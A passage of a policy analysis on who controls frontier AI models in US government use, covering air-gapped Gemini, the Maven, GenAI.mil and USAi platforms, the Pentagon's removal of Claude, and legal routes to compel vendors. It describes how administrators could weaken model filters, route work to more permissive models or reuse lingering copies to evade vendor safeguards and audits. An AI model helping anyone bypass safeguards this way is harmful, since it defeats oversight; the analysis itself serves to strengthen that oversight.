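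### What an operator can do without a copy

The lock stops people from taking the weights, but, as with Claude Gov, a faction might need only ordinary accounts to misuse the model on the machines where it is installed.

Google Cloud's *Documentation audiences for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* suggests who could arrange this. It divides the staff at a typical site into three groups. Infrastructure operators maintain the hardware, install updates and watch security alerts. Platform administrators manage accounts and access rules and can view logs. Application operators build and run the tools that other officials use. Google notes that organizations divide these jobs differently. The platform administrators look like the most useful allies for a faction, since they could give its members access and would know what the logs contain.

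It is unclear whether local staff can also loosen the filters. In Google's public cloud, customers can change the thresholds at which some filters block an answer, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*. Google's public documents do not describe equivalent settings for Gemini on air-gapped machines or show which filters Google supplies there.

Where the filters run could matter more than how strict they are when delivered. If Google builds them into the software that the hardware checks, that check would protect the filters as well as the weights, because a local administrator who removes the filters should lose access to the key and be unable to start the model. If the filters run in ordinary software outside the protected memory, the administrator can probably change them or route requests around them. Nvidia's statements cover the secrecy of models and data and do not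 establish which design Google uses.

Fine-tuning can also change what a model refuses. Google's terms give the customer sole access to the versions it fine-tunes and bar Google from accessing them, even after the agreement ends. This sensibly protects an agency's data, but it also means Google cannot check whether fine-tuning has weakened a version's refusals.

The remaining limits are contractual. Google's terms incorporate its Prohibited Use Policy, which Google can update at any time, and forbid attempts to extract parts of a model. Google could not watch for violations of the policy on a disconnected machine, just as Anthropic could not with Claude Gov. A large government customer may have negotiated different terms.

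### Logs and the off switch

An air-gapped site has no outside connection, so no logs leave it automatically. The platform stores activity and audit logs locally, according to its Google Cloud datasheet. The customer can choose how long to keep them and can send copies to its own security system. In April 2026 Sambi announced a gateway that records every request to a model. It is unclear from the announcement whether those records include the text of the prompts and answers.

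Google may still learn some information from people. Its terms require the customer to report a security breach promptly, such as someone other than a Designated Person getting access to the models. If Google's employees operate the site, they may also see security alerts. But they would be subject to the government's secrecy rules, and confidential computing may hide the prompts from them.

That privacy makes oversight harder. The engineers who maintain a machine are among the few outsiders who might notice an office misusing a model, and this technology is designed to keep them from seeing what users type. Google's documentation also places compliance auditors in the platform administrator group, alongside the people who manage access. Sending the logs to an inspector general would help here too, especially if the administrators could not shorten the platform's retention period.

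Google's terms let it immediately suspend or terminate a customer's use of its models if the customer breaks the security rules, and of its AI services if it suspects reverse engineering. But Google can't send a shutdown command to a disconnected machine, and the datasheet says the platform is built to stay disconnected "in perpetuity". Google could have put an expiry date on the software or the key, but its public documents don't mention one for Gemini. If Google employees run the site, they could switch the machine off in person, provided the agency lets them in.

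Updates depend on local staff, as they do at Los Alamos, but Google's terms require a customer who operates the platform to install each new release within 30 days of Google's notice. An agency that refused would breach its contract and might lose support, though the old version would probably keep working.

Cirrascale's method gives the vendor more certainty. According to VentureBeat, customers who can never connect their machine get a new model by exchanging the whole server, and the old one is purged. An outsider could then confirm that the old model was gone. However, a classified site might not let the old server leave intact, and the customer still has to let someone in to make the exchange.

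### Who holds each power

The comparison below is with an unencrypted copy that an agency runs on its own hardware. Los Alamos probably has something close to this on Venado, though that is an inference.

| Power | Gemini on an air-gapped machine | A plain copy on agency hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Having a readable copy | Google. The agency probably has only an encrypted one | The vendor and the agency |
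| Having machines to run it | The machine is on the agency's premises. Google, a partner or the agency operates it. Google has its own | The agency. The vendor has its own |
| Changing the gate | Google, through new versions. The agency decides who has accounts. Its power over filters is unknown | The agency |
| Seeing the logs | The agency, and probably the operator in part. Google sees none unless it operates the site | The agency, if it keeps any |
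| Ending use | The agency. Google has the contractual right, but whether it has the technical means is unknown | The agency |

Locking the weights matters most when someone wants to take the model elsewhere. An administrator with an unlocked copy could move it to other servers, where no auditor would know to look. If Gemini's weights are locked, a faction has to keep using a machine whose location the agency knows, and a foreign spy who steals the disks gets nothing useful.

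The lock offers much less protection if the faction controls the site. An expiring key would help, because the faction would eventually need Google to renew it. But the agency would then also depend on Google, and many agencies want a machine in their own building partly to avoid that. A key that lasted a year might be a reasonable compromise, because Google could not use it to interrupt an operation at short notice and a group that seized the machine could not run the model indefinitely.

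## Platforms between agency and vendor: Maven, GenAI.mil and USAi

Many officials use frontier models through an intermediary platform and never deal with the vendor. The US government has three large platforms of this kind: the Maven Smart System, which Palantir operates for the Pentagon; GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own platform; and USAi, which belongs to the General Services Administration (GSA). The operators do not need a copy of any model's weights, but they have a lot of influence over who uses which model and for what.

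### One request through a platform

Suppose a benefits officer at a civilian agency uses USAi to summarize an applicant's file. The platform checks who she is and which models her account can use. It may attach documents and add standing instructions to her question, such as a warning against giving legal advice. It then sends everything to a model, which a user, an administrator or a program can choose. Engineers call this choice "routing". The vendor or a cloud company runs the model, and the platform returns the answer and records the exchange.

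The vendor holds the weights in this example, but GSA runs the platform and the officer's agency holds the logs. According to GSA, its USAi team does not own or manage the records of what people at other agencies type. Each agency's administrators can read that agency's records for a limited time before the system automatically deletes them.

GSA, the agencies and the vendor share control over how a model is used. GSA can remove a model from the platform. Each agency can control who uses which models and change settings through an administrator's console, as FedTech (2025) reports. The vendor can train the model to refuse some requests and may also run filters. However, the vendor may see only the text that the platform sends, without the user's name or reason for asking. The user's agency knows both but cannot retrain the model.

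### Maven

Maven began in 2017 as a project to analyze drone video. Palantir has since built it into a command system that draws on more than 150 data sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Language models, added later, help analysts sort through the data and write briefs.

Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that a Marine Corps message calls Maven a "government-owned, contractor-operated, commercial software platform" containing Pentagon-owned data. The Department of Energy describes Los Alamos in almost the same words. "Owned" is slightly odd for software that the Marine Corps pays to license, so it may refer to the Pentagon's installation rather than Palantir's code. "Operated" is clearer, and presumably means that Palantir's engineers maintain the software that every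 request passes through, whichever vendor's model answers it.

A March 2026 memo gave the Army responsibility for Maven's contracts and moved oversight to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer, Tom's Hardware reports. Since October 1, Marines in every command, including the reserves, have been able to get Maven accounts on any network they are authorized to use. The previous license covered only certain commands and one Secret network, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). The Pentagon owns the data, possibly including the logs, but the public descriptions do not show who can read the logs.

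James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said in September that Maven had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, also quotes Cameron Stanley, the Chief Digital and AI Officer, as saying that Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day. It is unclear how many of those strikes involved a language model, but an approval step that works for a few cases a day could easily become a formality at that pace.

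### GenAI.mil and USAi

GenAI.mil is mainly for office work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on August 31, 2026. All three are approved for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Gemini probably runs in Google's own cloud, but it is less clear who hosts ChatGPT and Grok.

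Stanley's office has a task force for GenAI.mil and probably runs the platform. The office also oversees Maven, so a fairly small group under one official may have authority over both.

Users of GenAI.mil can choose a model for each task. A defense official suggested Gemini for search and ChatGPT for work with text, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). OpenAI says that the data stays inside the government's environment and is not used to train its public models. This offers some protection against the vendor but does not settle who inside the government can read the logs.

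Mazol said 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, about half a million of them nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a higher number. Mazol's figure was probably out of date, because Stanley had already given that figure around the start of July (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

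Mazol also said the Pentagon would bring frontier models to its Secret and Top Secret networks and to special access programs, which restrict information to a short list of people. Fewer people in those programs could notice misuse, so it matters more that someone outside them reads the logs.

GSA launched USAi in August 2025 to let agencies try AI models for free. MeriTalk's *GSA Begins Charging Agencies for USAi* reports that agencies have had to pay for it since September 2026. The platform runs in the cloud and offers models from several vendors. Unlike Maven, USAi was built at least partly by GSA's own staff. There is no reliable public count of its users.

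USAi also has an API, which GSA uses to connect models to its own applications, for example to draft acquisition documents. A program may send these requests without an official typing them, so the log might identify only the application. An investigator would then need the application's records to find out who started the work.

### Replacing Claude

On February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, which was then part of Maven and other classified systems. The order tested how easily a platform's operator can replace a model.

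A source close to Palantir said "it's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones", according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* This is plausible for the routing itself, since an administrator may only have to change a setting if both models are already installed and accept requests in a similar form.

The work around the model takes longer. A replacement needs security approval before it goes onto a classified network, and staff have to disconnect the old model from each tool that uses it. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Sources in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* estimated that the replacement would take between three months and more than a year. They said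 operators would have to reconfigure the data going into the models, revise how they shared data with intelligence agencies, and check that the replacements worked as expected.

Switching models could also mean switching cloud providers. According to Defense One, Claude was the easiest model to install on Amazon Web Services, which supplied the largest part of the Pentagon's shared cloud. Google ran Gemini on its own cloud, OpenAI worked mainly with Microsoft, and xAI partnered with Oracle. Replacing Claude might therefore change who owned the machines and who could read the weights on them, even if analysts saw the same interface.

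People also had to adjust, and Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the replacement made different ones. Reviewers may then miss the new model's errors, which would weaken any checkpoint that depends on human review.

On September 10, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the talks with Anthropic, said about 90% of the work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven's users now had ChatGPT and Grok. Michael conceded that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model.

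The Pentagon told the BBC on October 5 that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", about five weeks after its deadline. But the BBC's sources, including former defense officials and contractors, said the Pentagon had still been using Claude the week before. Several said Claude was embedded in Maven (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC story carried by MyJoyOnline).

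This is hard to reconcile with Michael's account. He may have meant that a replacement was ready for all the Maven work, while some analysts kept using Claude. Or some of the sources may have been out of date. Anyone with the platform's logs could settle the question if the logs record which model answered each request, but the Pentagon has not published them. Anthropic never had access to them, so it could not check either.

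The replacement took just over seven months, well within Defense One's range. Maven's design may have spared the Pentagon from rebuilding the whole system, but it did not make the change quick. The Pentagon could keep using Claude during those months. If Anthropic had been able to stop the model without notice, other models on the same platform would have helped only if the Pentagon had already approved them and tested them on the same work.

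Civilian agencies have moved in the other direction. On October 27, GSA expanded its discount on Claude for federal, state and local governments, while Anthropic was still seeking a rehearing over its Pentagon designation. Anthropic said about 500 government organizations used the model, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*.

### What became of the old copies

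The Pentagon's statement was about use and did not mention deletion. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* quotes the same sentence and adds no detail about the copies. If an administrator routes requests to a different model, the old weights stay in place until someone removes them. Several versions may be stored, since every update to Claude Gov was a complete new model, and the machines' operators may also have kept backups.

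Most of these files were probably on a cloud company's machines, and the company might have had a legitimate reason to keep some of them. Defense One reported that intelligence agencies also used Claude widely, and they may have shared a classified cloud with the Pentagon. If any of those agencies could still use Claude, the company would have needed to keep it running for them.

Some copies remained outside the classified networks. Anthropic said in October that certain Claude models were still approved for Pentagon data up to Impact Level 5 in Amazon's government cloud. A model can therefore stay installed and approved in a cloud after the Pentagon says it has stopped using it. This doesn't establish what happened to the copies on the classified networks.

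An old copy that is still running could be useful to a faction, since auditors may not look for use of a model that has officially been removed. A platform administrator could restore the connection to it. If the cloud company has stopped the model but kept the files, someone at the company would have to help restart it. The Pentagon may have required certificates of deletion from the companies involved, but it has not published any.

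### The administrator's choice of model

On a platform with several models, the administrator may be able to loosen the limits on an office's work by switching it to another model, without changing any weights or filters. OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed by February to let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Models can still behave differently under similar contract terms, because each vendor trains its model differently and may use different filters.

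If an office can use all three models, the practical limits are those of whichever model is most permissive for the task. The administrator who decides which models the office can use is therefore part of the gate. This differs from having an ungated copy because each model keeps its own gates and the administrator cannot offer a model that nobody has installed. But a faction may not care if one of the available models will do the work. A vendor whose model refused the work might never learn that another vendor's model had done it.

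Administrators also have good reasons to move work between models. Stanley said in September that the Pentagon was short of computing capacity and needed to match the size of a model to the task. Michael said users found Grok much faster than ChatGPT or Claude. A change made to avoid a vendor's limits could look like an ordinary decision about cost or speed, especially if the same team switches models every week.

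One protection would be to record every routing change, with a reason, and send the record to an inspector general. The administrator would then have to explain a bad decision to someone who does not depend on the platform, although the record would not prevent it. Adding a model to the platform needs similar scrutiny, because one very permissive model can undo much of the restraint in the others.

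Having several models also reduces the government's dependence on any one vendor, but vendors lose some of their ability to limit misuse. A company that keeps a strict filter may lose work to a competitor on the same platform, so it has a commercial reason to relax the filter.

### Why one platform may be safer than many

Mazol said about 80,000 people in the Pentagon were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began, mostly through models that organizations such as the Air Force's research laboratory had built for themselves. If every office has its own tool, an inspector has to find them all and work out what each one records. With a shared platform, the inspector can start with one list of accounts and one set of logs. Officials also need to test a new model only once before many offices can use it, and they can remove it from all of them at the same time, as GSA did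 when it suspended Claude in February.

USAi's console offers some of this for civilian agencies. According to GSA, an agency can use it to monitor and control its API use from one place. FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* reports that Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, said he was working to standardize telemetry (automatic records of how people use a system). Standard records would make it much easier to compare agencies and notice unusual use.

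A good platform may also keep people from using private accounts. One US official told Vincent in September that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could replace four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil had no API and did not let users build agents. The complaint about agents seems at odds with Stanley's count of more than 100,000 on the platform, though the official and Stanley may define "agent" differently. It is unclear whether the official did government work at home. If staff do such work on private accounts, government logs do not record it and the agency's gates do not apply.

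This argument is convincing when the danger is a careless employee or an individual who breaks the rules. It is weaker against a faction that includes the platform's administrators, because they could use the same central controls to change access for many offices and perhaps hide the changes. On USAi, at least, GSA runs the software while each agency's administrators have the logs of that agency's requests. But those administrators may also be the people who grant access, and the automatic deletion could remove evidence before an investigation begins. Sending the inspector general a copy of the logs before they are deleted would reduce both problems.

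### Who holds each power

The table covers the models that officials reach through each platform. "Probably" marks an inference from how such platforms and cloud services normally work.

| Power | Maven | GenAI.mil | USAi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having a readable copy | The vendors, and probably the cloud companies. Palantir does not need one; whether it has any is unknown | The vendors, and probably the cloud companies | The vendors, and probably the cloud companies |
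| Having machines to run it | Probably the cloud companies. The vendors have their own | Cloud companies, which may include the vendors | Cloud companies, which may include the vendors |
| Changing the gate | Commands help decide who has accounts. Palantir probably can change the platform's settings. The vendors control training and perhaps filters | The Pentagon decides which models to offer, and users choose among them. The vendors control training and perhaps filters | GSA decides which models to offer. Each agency decides who uses them. The vendors control training and perhaps filters |
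| Seeing the logs | Unknown. The Pentagon owns the data, and Palantir probably has some technical access | Probably the Pentagon. Vendors' access is unknown | Each agency's administrators, for a limited time. GSA has account information |
| Ending use | The Pentagon. Palantir probably could cut off access | The Pentagon | GSA for everyone, or an agency for its own staff |

The second row may change for the Pentagon. Mazol said in September that the Pentagon had asked Congress to fund "AI Arsenal", a program that would include government-owned data centers run by contractors. If vendors' models moved there, the Pentagon could own the machines as well as control the accounts and keep the logs. A vendor that wanted to keep some control would then have to lock its weights, as Google does, or refuse to supply them.

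## Whether the government can demand the model itself

Paying to use a closed model does not entitle the Pentagon to a readable copy of it, even if the model runs in the Pentagon's own data center. The right to a copy would have to come from the purchase terms or from a law that lets the government order a vendor to supply one. Purchase terms rarely include it for a model developed with private money. The most likely law, the Defense Production Act, is broad but largely untested for demands like this.

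### What an ordinary purchase includes

The Pentagon's standard purchasing rules are in the DFARS, short for Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement. They grade the government's rights mainly by who paid for development. These are the usual grades for software that a contractor develops for the Pentagon:

| Who paid | Grade | What the Pentagon may do |
|---|---|---|
| The government | Unlimited rights | Use, change and release the software for any purpose |
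| Both sides | Government purpose rights | Use it freely inside the government and share it with other contractors for government work |
| The contractor | Restricted rights | Run it on one computer at a time, keep backups and make changes, with tight limits on sharing |
| Any of these | Negotiated rights | Whatever the two sides agree, within limits |

Technical data, such as drawings and repair manuals, have a similar scale. Weights are data that only work as part of a program, so it isn't obvious which scale applies to them. Private investors paid for most of the training of frontier models, so a model would normally get the lowest grade on either scale.

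The government may have one argument for demanding the model itself. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, an article for business lawyers, explains that the Pentagon usually seeks rights in the data it needs to operate, maintain and install equipment and to train people to use it. A government lawyer could argue that these rights cover the weights, because nobody can operate a model without them. But the rights are meant for things like manuals, and a court would probably hesitate to extend them to the product itself.

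A right to use software also does not give the government a copy. The contract has to list the software as something the vendor will deliver, or let the Pentagon order it later. An agency could therefore have generous rights in a model and still be unable to run it without the vendor.

The grades do not normally apply to commercial products, which is how most frontier models reach the government. The Pentagon instead accepts the license that the vendor offers other customers, unless it conflicts with federal law or does not meet the Pentagon's needs. The rules let the Pentagon negotiate for more rights but not demand them as a condition of buying, because a company with mostly private customers might refuse to sell if a sale meant giving up its main asset. Anthropic makes Claude Gov only for national security customers, so the company and the Pentagon could disagree about whether it is a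 commercial product.

The vendors' licenses grant few rights. Anthropic's terms for government buyers grant no rights to its intellectual property beyond those expressly stated. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to reverse engineer its services or, with some exceptions, to use a model's answers to develop a competing one. An agency that accepted these terms also could not lawfully use its access to build an imitation of the model.

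The Pentagon has good reasons to want more. In August 2025 it published a guide for its contracting officers on intellectual property in AI systems. Trope describes its aim as securing the rights to use, maintain, repair and upgrade a system throughout its life. The guide follows decades of trouble over such rights in weapons programs. A 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Army and Air Force lacked data rights they needed to maintain equipment such as the C-17 and F-22 aircraft. When only the original maker can do the work, it can charge more.

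The comparison with aircraft is limited because a C-17 may fly for decades, while a frontier model can fall behind its competitors within a year. With the weights, the Pentagon could keep an old model running and train it further, but producing a true successor would also take the vendor's training data, software and engineers. A copy of the weights therefore protects the Pentagon against losing the model it has, but does much less to reduce its dependence on the vendor.

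### The 2025 prototype agreements

The Pentagon made its largest frontier AI deals outside the ordinary contract system. On July 14, 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). Anthropic called its award a two-year "prototype other transaction agreement", which is neither a standard procurement contract nor a grant. Congress created this type of agreement partly to attract companies that avoid government work because of its rules.

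The Decoder describes these agreements as a flexible approach outside standard procurement rules. The DFARS grades apply only if the parties adopt them, so rights in a model are negotiable. A vendor might get a clause that keeps its weights out of government hands under all circumstances, or a keen buyer might get a copy it could not have obtained under the commercial rules.

The public is also less likely to find out which. The journalist Jack Poulson, writing about an OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command, notes that other transaction agreements are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending website. This makes the papers that The Intercept obtained with the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology especially useful, even though many pages are heavily redacted.

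According to The Intercept, all four companies agreed to provide access to their best language models and build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". The Pentagon could give them test data and briefings on missions and threats. In return, the companies would brief the Pentagon on how their models performed and what future models might do, forecast risks, and join tabletop exercises that simulate crises. The contracts also refer to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

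The Intercept's reporting does not mention any terms on who owns the refined models, whether anyone must deliver weights, how either side can terminate, or what then happens to the other side's property. The documents may well contain such terms, since government agreements normally cover termination. The wording it does report sounds more like a service than a transfer of models. Even the disputed copy of P00003 lists testing and refining OpenAI's "mission models" as the deliverables. But this is weak evidence, because the government blacked out deliverables added in later versions of the agreements, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Those deliverables could include a transfer of weights.

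The agreements' termination terms could matter as much as ownership. Under an ordinary federal contract, a vendor that thinks the Pentagon has broken the agreement usually cannot stop work. Trope points to a standard clause that requires the contractor to "proceed diligently" and comply with the contracting officer's decisions until the dispute is over. A vendor that discovered a forbidden use might therefore have to keep serving the office responsible during the dispute. An other transaction agreement need not include that clause, so OpenAI's ability to cut off the Pentagon for crossing a red line depends partly on whether its agreement includes it.

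A vendor can also leave more slowly by waiting for its contract to end, as Google did with its early work on Maven. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract. Management declined, and Trope thinks it probably had no right to cancel. Stopping work could also have damaged Google's record in the government's contractor performance reports, which officials consult when they award new contracts. Google completed its commitment, did not seek a follow-on, and won other defense and intelligence work within three years. Waiting is fairly safe for the vendor, but it does nothing about misuse in the meantime and would not retrieve a copy already on a government machine.

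The contract money probably gives the Pentagon less leverage than the headlines suggested. HigherGov records OpenAI's agreement as worth up to $1,999,999, about 1% of the announced ceiling. The database may be missing later orders, but the Pentagon doesn't have to spend up to the ceiling. For companies with billions in revenue, losing the contract would hurt much less than losing every customer that also does business with the military.

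### What Hegseth threatened

Accounts of what Hegseth wanted when he threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act in February 2026 are imprecise. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials threatened to invoke the Act so they could use the software without the company's agreement. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, relays a report that Hegseth demanded a signed document granting "full access" to the model. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei described a threat to force the removal of safeguards. The law firm Jones Walker read the threat as an attempt to make a company redesign its product.

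"Full access" could mean use without contractual limits, a model trained to refuse less, or a copy of the weights. None of the four descriptions specifies a copy of the weights, and the Pentagon already had Claude running on its cloud provider's machines.

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that its main section on compulsion gives the president two kinds of power. The first lets the government move its orders to the front of the queue. With Claude, the government would get the same service as other customers, only sooner. The government uses this power routinely, including for software, and Rozenshtein regards it as settled.

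The second goes further. The president can require a capable company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defense. Presidents used this to ration copper and aluminum in the 1950s and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. But James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, has documented that presidents have used the allocation power very little since the Korean War. Few court decisions show how far it extends.

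The Biden administration used the Act to make AI developers report on their training runs, test results and model weights, under an order that has since been rescinded. Republicans called this overreach at the time, although requiring developers to disclose information is a much weaker power than requiring them to hand over a model.

### Could the Act reach a model?

The government could most easily defend a demand for the same Claude without Anthropic's contractual limits. It could argue that the weights and abilities are unchanged, so it is asking for an existing product on new terms. Anthropic could reply that its limits are part of the service and that it sells no version without them. The regulations let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Charlie Bullock, another lawyer whom Rozenshtein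 cites, thinks neither argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power gives the government a slight advantage.

The later evidence about Claude Gov seems to help the government on this point. Judge Lin found that the usage policy was purely contractual, so an order removing it would have changed what the Pentagon was allowed to do with the model without requiring Anthropic to build anything.

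Retraining is a harder demand to justify. The Act's definition of services includes developing a "critical technology item", and the government could argue that this covers a new version of Claude. But a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security have claimed the power to make companies accept orders for things the companies do not normally supply, but Baker argues that Congress would have needed to grant that power clearly. By default, the regulations also let a company refuse an order for an item it does not supply. Courts have also become more skeptical of agencies that claim vast powers under vague laws. The Supreme Court recently relied on this principle, known as the major questions doctrine, when it struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

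The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A federal magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that the government wanted authority Congress had chosen not to give it. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a much older law that lets courts issue orders in support of their work. The government would start from a better position under the Defense Production Act, which expressly allows some compulsion. Anthropic might also argue that forced retraining violates the First Amendment by making it express values it rejects. Courts have not settled whether training a model is a form of expression, and Lin's First Amendment ruling doesn't resolve this because it concerned retaliation for the company's public statements.

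A demand for the weights would fall between these two. The model already exists, so nobody would have to create it, and the Act's definition of "materials" covers products and the technical information that goes with them. The government could add that Anthropic had already supplied Claude Gov to the Pentagon or its contractor as a finished model. OpenAI would have similar difficulty claiming that it never supplies copies, because it put o3 on the supercomputer at Los Alamos. Google could more plausibly say that it offers Gemini only in locked machines and that a readable copy is a different product.

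The history of the Act favors the vendors. It originally had a separate title that let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that title to lapse in 1953. If allocation already included a power to take what the government needed, the title would have been largely unnecessary. Directing a company's output to the military also differs from taking the asset that produces it. A steelmaker that sends all its steel to the army still has its mill, but a vendor that hands over readable weights has given its customer the means to do without it, at least until the model becomes outdated.

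The Act seems strong enough to let the government demand priority access. Whether it lets the government remove contractual limits is debatable, and it is doubtful that it lets the government require retraining or take a readable copy from a vendor that has never supplied one. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, an Associated Press explainer by Grantham-Philips, similarly reports that some experts considered the threatened use of the Act unprecedented and open to challenge.

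No court appears to have decided any of this. By February 27 the administration had apparently dropped the threat in favor of the supply-chain designation, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law, so Anthropic's two lawsuits were about the designations. Congress must also periodically renew the compulsion powers. It had last extended them through September 2026, so any later order would need another extension.

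A company could lose control of its weights before a judge rules on the government's demand for them. The Act makes willful disobedience a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison. Bullock expects that a company would comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can take days to get. That works reasonably well for a demand to change contract terms, since a judge can restore the old ones. If the company has handed over a readable file of the weights, a judge can order the government to delete it, but it is hard to prove that no copy remains. A company facing a demand for weights would need to go to court before delivering them, or offer supervised access while the court considers the case.

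### How much protection a contract gives

A contract gives a vendor reasonable protection against ordinary officials, who generally try to follow agreements and have lawyers to remind them of the terms. It gives weaker protection against a determined president. If the government breaks a license, the usual remedy is money rather than an order to stop using the product. The vendor also has to discover the breach first, and it may not have access to the logs.

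Keeping the weights out of the customer's hands preserves the chance for a judge to review a government demand before it takes effect, which a contract cannot do. If the only readable copies are on the vendor's machines, the government has to ask for one, and the vendor can refuse and go to court. If a government contractor already has a readable copy on a machine it runs, officials can use it first and leave the vendor to sue later.

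The government can still put pressure on other parts of the vendor's business. Rozenshtein observed that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change a company's behavior. Anthropic refused anyway, and the government then used a different power to make two designations, one of which survived in the D.C. Circuit. DW reported that the Pentagon left Anthropic out when it made classified agreements with other AI companies in the spring. The next vendor will know that it could lose more than one contract if it refuses.

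Amodei called the two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to security. They are in tension, but a government could believe both that it needs a product and that it can't trust the supplier, and that would be the best argument for demanding a copy. In May, Emil Michael said Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk but called Mythos, its model with advanced cyber abilities, "a separate national security moment", according to DW. If a model like that became decisive in a war, a president might be unwilling to leave its only copies with a company he distrusted.

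There is a reasonable case for letting him act. Democracies have long let governments direct private industry in emergencies, and few people would want a company's board to decide whether the country could use a vital technology. But priority access would meet most emergency needs, and the vendor's engineers could still notice misuse unless secrecy rules kept them out.

Compulsion could also help a faction overcome some people's resistance. An engineer who might refuse an improper request from an official would find it harder to refuse an order that cited the president's authority and carried criminal penalties. But the order would have to go to a company with lawyers, executives and a motive to challenge it, so a small group that wanted an ungated copy would probably prefer to persuade one administrator quietly. The Act is more useful to a president who already commands the institution and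 wants to push past its usual limits.

Courts can stop such a president, and have done so in wartime. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. The case remains the best precedent for a vendor facing a seizure that no statute authorizes. It would help less if a court decided that the Defense Production Act authorized the order. The D.C. Circuit's reluctance in April to interfere with how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war suggests that judges may be slow to act.

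Congress can act more directly by letting the Act's powers expire or narrowing them at the next renewal. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned in February that using the Act against American companies would break bipartisan support for it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). A document from Senator Warner's office criticized the Pentagon's January AI strategy as "conspicuously silent" on governance and objected to its disregard for legal oversight. Both complaints came from Democrats, who controlled neither chamber, so the complaints had limited immediate effect.

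Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar, argues in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) that contracts between the Pentagon and AI companies are increasingly setting the rules for military AI, and may be poorly suited to questions such as surveillance. Rozenshtein likewise thinks Congress should write those rules. A contract binds only its parties, which do not include the people with the most at stake in a surveillance program.

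The annual defense authorization act, which sets policy for the Pentagon, usually contains such rules. The fiscal year 2027 act is the first that Congress has had to draft since the dispute, so it may contain new rights to models or limits on vendors' restrictions. A useful provision would require the Pentagon to notify Congress before it compels a vendor to hand over weights, and would give the vendor time to go to court. The government would keep its emergency access to the service in the meantime, so the delay should do it little harm.

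## The General Services Administration's draft AI clause

Congress is considering new law, and in 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency behind USAi, published two drafts of a standard clause for AI purchases. The clause would override a vendor's terms wherever the two conflict. It mostly concerns data protection, but it would also settle much of the question of who has custody of a model.

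### From March to June

GSA published *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first of the two, on March 6, a week after the government's break with Anthropic. That dispute may not have prompted the clause, since *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) dates an earlier version to January. GSA planned to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts through which agencies buy commercial products. After requests from industry, it gave vendors two more weeks to comment and left the clause out of the schedule's upcoming update, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

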